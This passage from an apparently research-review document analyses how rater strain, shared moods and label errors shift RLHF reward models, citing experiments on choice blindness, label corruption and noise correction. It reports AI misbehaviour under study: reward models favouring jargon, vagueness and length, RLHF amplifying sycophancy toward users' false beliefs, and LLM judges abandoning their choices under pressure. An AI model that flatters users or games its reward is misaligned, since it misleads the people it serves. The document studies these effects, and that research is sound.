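Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work out what would happen to a shift if they are right that strain changes raters' choices. Let p0 be the probability that an unstrained rater prefers Response 1, δ (delta) the amount by which strain raises it, and f the fraction of labels that come from strained raters. The average probability is then

(1 - f) × p0 + f × (p0 + δ) = p0 + fδ

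If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters (f = 0.2) and strain adds 15 percentage points (δ = 0.15), the average rises by three points, for example from 0.50 to 0.53.

The reward model then fits that average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds of preferring the first response. An average of 0.50 gives a difference of 0, and an average of 0.53 gives log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

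Finally, training adjusts the language model to earn more reward, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The authors write λ (lambda) for the strength of that penalty, instead of β. In the ideal solution, the probability of a response is proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward/λ)

A gain of 0.12 in reward over another response therefore multiplies the odds that the language model writes the favoured one by exp(0.12/λ), which is 1.13 if λ = 1 and about 3.3 if λ = 0.1. If the model started out writing two equally good responses equally often, it would now write the favoured one 53% of the time with λ = 1, which matches how often the raters chose it, and 77% of the time with λ = 0.1.

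| Shift in the average label | Change in reward difference | Change in odds, λ = 1 | Change in odds, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points (f = 0.2, δ = 0.03) | 0.024 | × 1.02 | × 1.27 |
| 1 point (f = 0.1, δ = 0.10) | 0.040 | × 1.04 | × 1.49 |
| 3 points (f = 0.2, δ = 0.15) | 0.120 | × 1.13 | × 3.3 |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the inputs in the lower two rows as illustrations, and nobody has measured f or δ. The top row is closer to the laboratory evidence, because a δ of 0.03 is roughly what the average effect of disgust would produce if it influenced the judgement of only one response. Even with λ = 0.1, the favoured response's share would rise only from 50% to 56%. The values of λ also mean little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling both λ and every reward would produce the same language model.

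Training the language model amplifies real differences in quality in the same way as the error. Suppose 73 of 100 unstrained raters prefer Response 2, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1. With λ = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the ideal language model writes Response 1 about once for every 22,000 times it writes Response 2. If strain adds 0.12 to the reward of Response 1, the model writes it about once for every 6,600 times instead, a change no user would notice. Amplification therefore matters mainly when raters find the responses nearly equal, as they may when two replies give the same advice in different tones.

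The derivation assumes that the reward model fits each probability exactly. A real reward model uses the same parameters for many pairs, so it may miss a shift confined to a few prompts or extend it to prompts where raters' judgements did not shift. Training also stops short of the ideal solution. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge both limits and leave measuring the size of the effect in real systems to future work.

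### When raters share a mood

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk estimate how much information is lost when raters at the same site share a mood, using a formula from survey statistics called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n - 1) × ρ

n is the number of raters in each group, and ρ (rho) measures how much more alike raters are within a group than across groups. In their example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, each rater gives one label, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. If ρ is 0.2, the equivalent number is about 25.

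Correlation doesn't change the average shift, which is still fδ, but it makes the shift harder to detect. Even with 48 independent labels on an evenly split pair, the random error is typically about seven points, more than twice the three-point shift in the example.

However, this average is over all the datasets a company might have collected, and the company has only one. If the raters at each of five sites share a mood, and the moods favour different responses, their effects may not cancel. In the example above, they would typically leave a slant of about seven points in one direction or the other. The reward model would learn from that slant just as it would from one that all the raters shared.

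A ρ of 0.1 may be too high. On an evenly split item, the sites' shares would then vary with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, and a developer who compared sites would probably notice. Nobody has measured ρ among preference raters, and a high value could also come from shared training or culture.

### Raters who do not notice a changed choice

Raters might catch some bad labels themselves if they had to explain their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well people keep track of what they chose. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. After half the comparisons, they had to justify their choice on a page that showed only the response they had picked. For four pairs per person, the page showed the one they had rejected and presented it as their choice.

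Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9%). Psychologists call this failure to notice choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it when people chose between photographs of faces. One of Wu's participants had picked an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The page then showed a reply claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

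The experiment swapped the responses after participants had chosen, when an ordinary labelling system would already have recorded the choice correctly. Wu infers from the missed swaps that raters construct preferences during labelling, and that the training signal may therefore be unreliable. But a participant who missed the swap may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts she had preferred, or trusted the page, and neither would make her original choice wrong. In 69 cases, the justification described the response the participant had chosen, even though the other was on the screen. Only 42 justifications drew on the substituted response, and most of the rest were too vague to match to either.

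Many of the pairs may also have been close in quality. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and people can easily forget a choice they barely cared about. To find out whether the choices were stable, Wu would have had to show participants the same pairs again and ask them to choose again.

The experiment casts doubt on written justifications as a quality check. If a rater can defend a response she rejected, she can probably also defend one that her mood led her to choose.

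Wu then ran a similar test on fifteen language models acting as judges. Each model chose between two responses, and Wu calmly replied as if it had chosen the other. Nine models accepted the switch in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. When the models' first answers gave a choice without reasons, the acceptance rate rose significantly for four of the fifteen, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%.

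Open pressure was much more effective. When Wu told the models that the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91% across thirteen models. A coding error spoiled the test for two others. A developer who uses AI judges can avoid both problems by recording the first answer and ending the conversation there.

### Reward models trained on corrupted labels

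In a third experiment, Wu corrupted the training labels by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the Helpful and Harmless dataset's 160,800 training pairs. The share ranged from none to half. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs.

The reward margin is the average amount by which the preferred response outscores the rejected one. In Wu's experiment, swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for the smaller model, and swapping 32.6% halved it for the larger. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response scores higher, barely changed at first. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%. A developer who looked only at accuracy could miss a large loss of margin.

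A smaller margin can be correct, because the Bradley-Terry model should give a smaller difference in reward when raters agree less. For the pair on which 73 raters in 100 agree, randomly swapping about 23% of the labels would halve the correct reward difference. For a clearer pair, with a difference of 3, swapping 15% would be enough. The formula never requires more than 25%, even for a nearly even pair. Wu found 16.3% for the smaller model, which is within this range, and 32.6% for the larger one, which is above it, so the larger model lost its margin more slowly than an exact fit would have. A developer could offset a uniformly smaller margin by reducing λ.

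A change in which response scores higher is more serious. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller reward model ranked 11% of test pairs in the opposite order from the uncorrupted model, although some of that may be ordinary variation between training runs. Accuracy hardly fell because the new rankings of those pairs matched the test labels almost as often as the old ones had.

Wu's results also show that random label errors can bias rewards towards longer responses. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. As the labels became less informative, the reward model depended more on length.

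Wu also compared reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins and on the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs did far more damage and nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models. This would be a concern if moods mainly affect close decisions. But the result needs to be replicated on another dataset, because it is surprising: a reversed label on a clear pair produces a larger loss and should move the scores further. Wu also reversed all the close pairs, whereas an effect as small as that of disgust would change about three in 100.

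To test whether corrupted rewards lead to worse responses, Wu used best-of-N selection, in which a language model generates N responses and the one with the highest reward model score is selected. Wu used 200 prompts with up to 64 responses each, and scored the selected responses with the uncorrupted reward model. Selecting with that same model improved the score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased and disappeared when half of the labels were swapped.

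The corrupted reward models' own scores for their picks kept rising with N, which Wu calls an illusion of optimisation. The scores would have risen anyway, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of eight. Labels with half the pairs swapped at random contain no information about which response is better, so we should expect no gain from them. The results at lower levels of corruption are more informative, but the judge that scored them was trained on the same uncorrupted labels as the best performer.

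None of these swaps resembles an emotional shift. Randomly swapping labels moves uneven splits closer to 50% and leaves even splits unchanged. A mood that favours comforting responses would consistently move even splits towards the more comforting response.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested how well reward models tolerate random errors by reversing randomly chosen labels in four public datasets. Performance held up until 30 to 40% of the labels were reversed. The models became less confident, with probabilities closer to 0.5, but mostly did not start preferring the wrong response.

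Their figures are a little less reassuring than they look, because guessing alone gives 50% accuracy. With 30% of labels reversed, thirteen of sixteen combinations of model and dataset kept over 90% of their best accuracy, and the lowest kept 79%. A model that started at 70% accuracy and kept 79% of it would be at about 55%.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* tested something closer to a shift. It trained reward models on graded preferences and found that performance hardly changed when the grades were systematically too strong or too mild. Random errors lowered performance gradually. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, was 0.80 with 25% of labels corrupted and 0.76 with 50%. The result for systematic errors is good evidence that reward models can still perform well when raters use a scale too strongly or too mildly. But that kind of error doesn't necessarily favour one kind of response,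 whereas a mood-driven preference for comfort would.

### What noise correction assumes

Researchers have developed many methods for training on unreliable labels, but usually test them on random errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) follows what it calls a standard protocol, swapping the labels of a fixed share of pairs chosen uniformly at random. A method can do well on that test without protecting against a systematic shift in labels.

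Some methods look for individual labels that are probably wrong so that the developer can reverse them or soften them, for example by treating a choice as 90% certain instead of 100%. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that both help if the developer can identify the bad labels accurately. But a search for labels that disagree with the rest would miss the effect of a mood that most raters shared, and the developer might even "correct" the labels of raters whom the mood had not affected.

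*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) addresses the problem more closely by using features of each pair, such as length, to estimate the chance that its label is reversed. In tests where errors depended on the pair, its method outperformed the alternatives, and its estimates closely matched the true error rates. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains without a reward model, was among the methods most sensitive to errors, so omitting the reward model does not protect against them.

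The researchers could check those estimates because they knew the true error rates, but a developer with ordinary data doesn't know them. Suppose 53% of her labels favour comforting responses. Raters might be evenly split when unstrained, with strain adding three points, or they might prefer comfort 53% of the time regardless of strain. Both cases would give her the same dataset, so no method that uses only responses and choices can distinguish them. She would need other data, such as records of what raters had seen or a set of labels from rested raters.

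Another approach limits what the reward model can learn. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds the reward from named behaviours, each with a weight that a developer can inspect. In one test, Gemma, a Google language model, labelled responses according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Sycophancy towards the user received a positive weight, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. The remedy was to prohibit positive weights for undesirable behaviours.

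That works for behaviours nobody wants. Comfort is harder to handle because a grieving user may need it. The developer couldn't just forbid a positive weight on comfort, and she would have no obvious way to decide how large the weight should be.

### Slants that reward models already have

Comparing the slants in existing labels with those in reward models gives some idea of how training affects a small slant. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train several public reward models. When only one of the two responses used a list or similar structure, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time.

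The team then rewrote responses to increase one feature at a time, trying to keep everything else the same. Reward models often scored the version with more jargon or vaguer claims higher when people did not prefer it, and their choices differed from the human majority's in over half of the pairs for each of these two features. Across the five features studied, the amount of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's choices and -0.12 with people's.

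Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training magnifies subtle patterns in the labels, but part of the contrast between the labels and the reward models may come from recording only which response scores higher. By that measure, a reward model that gave jargon a bonus of just 0.01 would prefer the jargon-laden version of every otherwise identical pair. The original annotators compared responses that also differed in other ways, which would have hidden a small preference. The study shows more clearly that a reward model can often disagree with people about a feature even when the labels lean only a few percentage points one way.

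The team reduced the problem by adding training pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was always labeled the worse one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, without harming overall performance. A developer has to know which feature to exaggerate to write such pairs.

Sycophancy is the slant that researchers have analysed most fully. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, divide the responses to a user with a false belief into those that agree and those that correct him. Starting from a language model that agrees with probability p1 and corrects with probability p0, ideal training changes the rate of agreement by

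p1 × p0 × (m1 - m0)/Z

Here m1 and m0 are the averages of exp(reward/λ) for agreeing and correcting responses, and Z is the average for all responses. Agreement becomes more common if m1 is larger than m0.

The formula also shows that the effect depends on the starting model. Suppose every agreeing response receives a reward 0.12 higher than every correcting one, and λ = 0.1. A language model that agreed half of the time would then agree 77% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time would agree only about 3% of the time. Similarly, a slant towards long, comforting responses would have little effect on a model that hardly ever wrote them.

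The slant also depends on how win rates vary across responses, not just on how often raters prefer agreement overall. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat the correcting ones 60% of the time, while the tenth endorses something dangerous and wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. Yet the average reward for agreement is lower than for correction, because the Bradley-Terry model assigns the dangerous response a very low reward to fit its 1% win rate. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases can exist, and that a few responses with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the change when the penalty is weak. So measuring a lean in raters' choices would not be enough to predict what the language model does.

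To test their account, they used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses agreeing with the user and 64 correcting them. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the others. A language model that had been through reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its predecessor.

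This supports the step from reward to behaviour. The step from labels to reward depends on a proof that assumes unlimited data, and Shapira and colleagues didn't trace the scores back to particular raters. A reward model may also score a wrong answer higher only because it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They suggest that a rater might choose agreement because it feels more supportive, even when she doesn't share the user's belief. If so, strain that made her favour supportive replies more could also increase sycophancy, but the researchers didn't measure raters' moods.

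One proposed correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief, with the penalty just large enough to keep such agreement from becoming more common than in the starting model. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when the user only hints at his belief. A similar penalty for comforting responses would be even harder to apply, since the developer would have to separate responses that raters under strain overvalued from those that would have helped the user.
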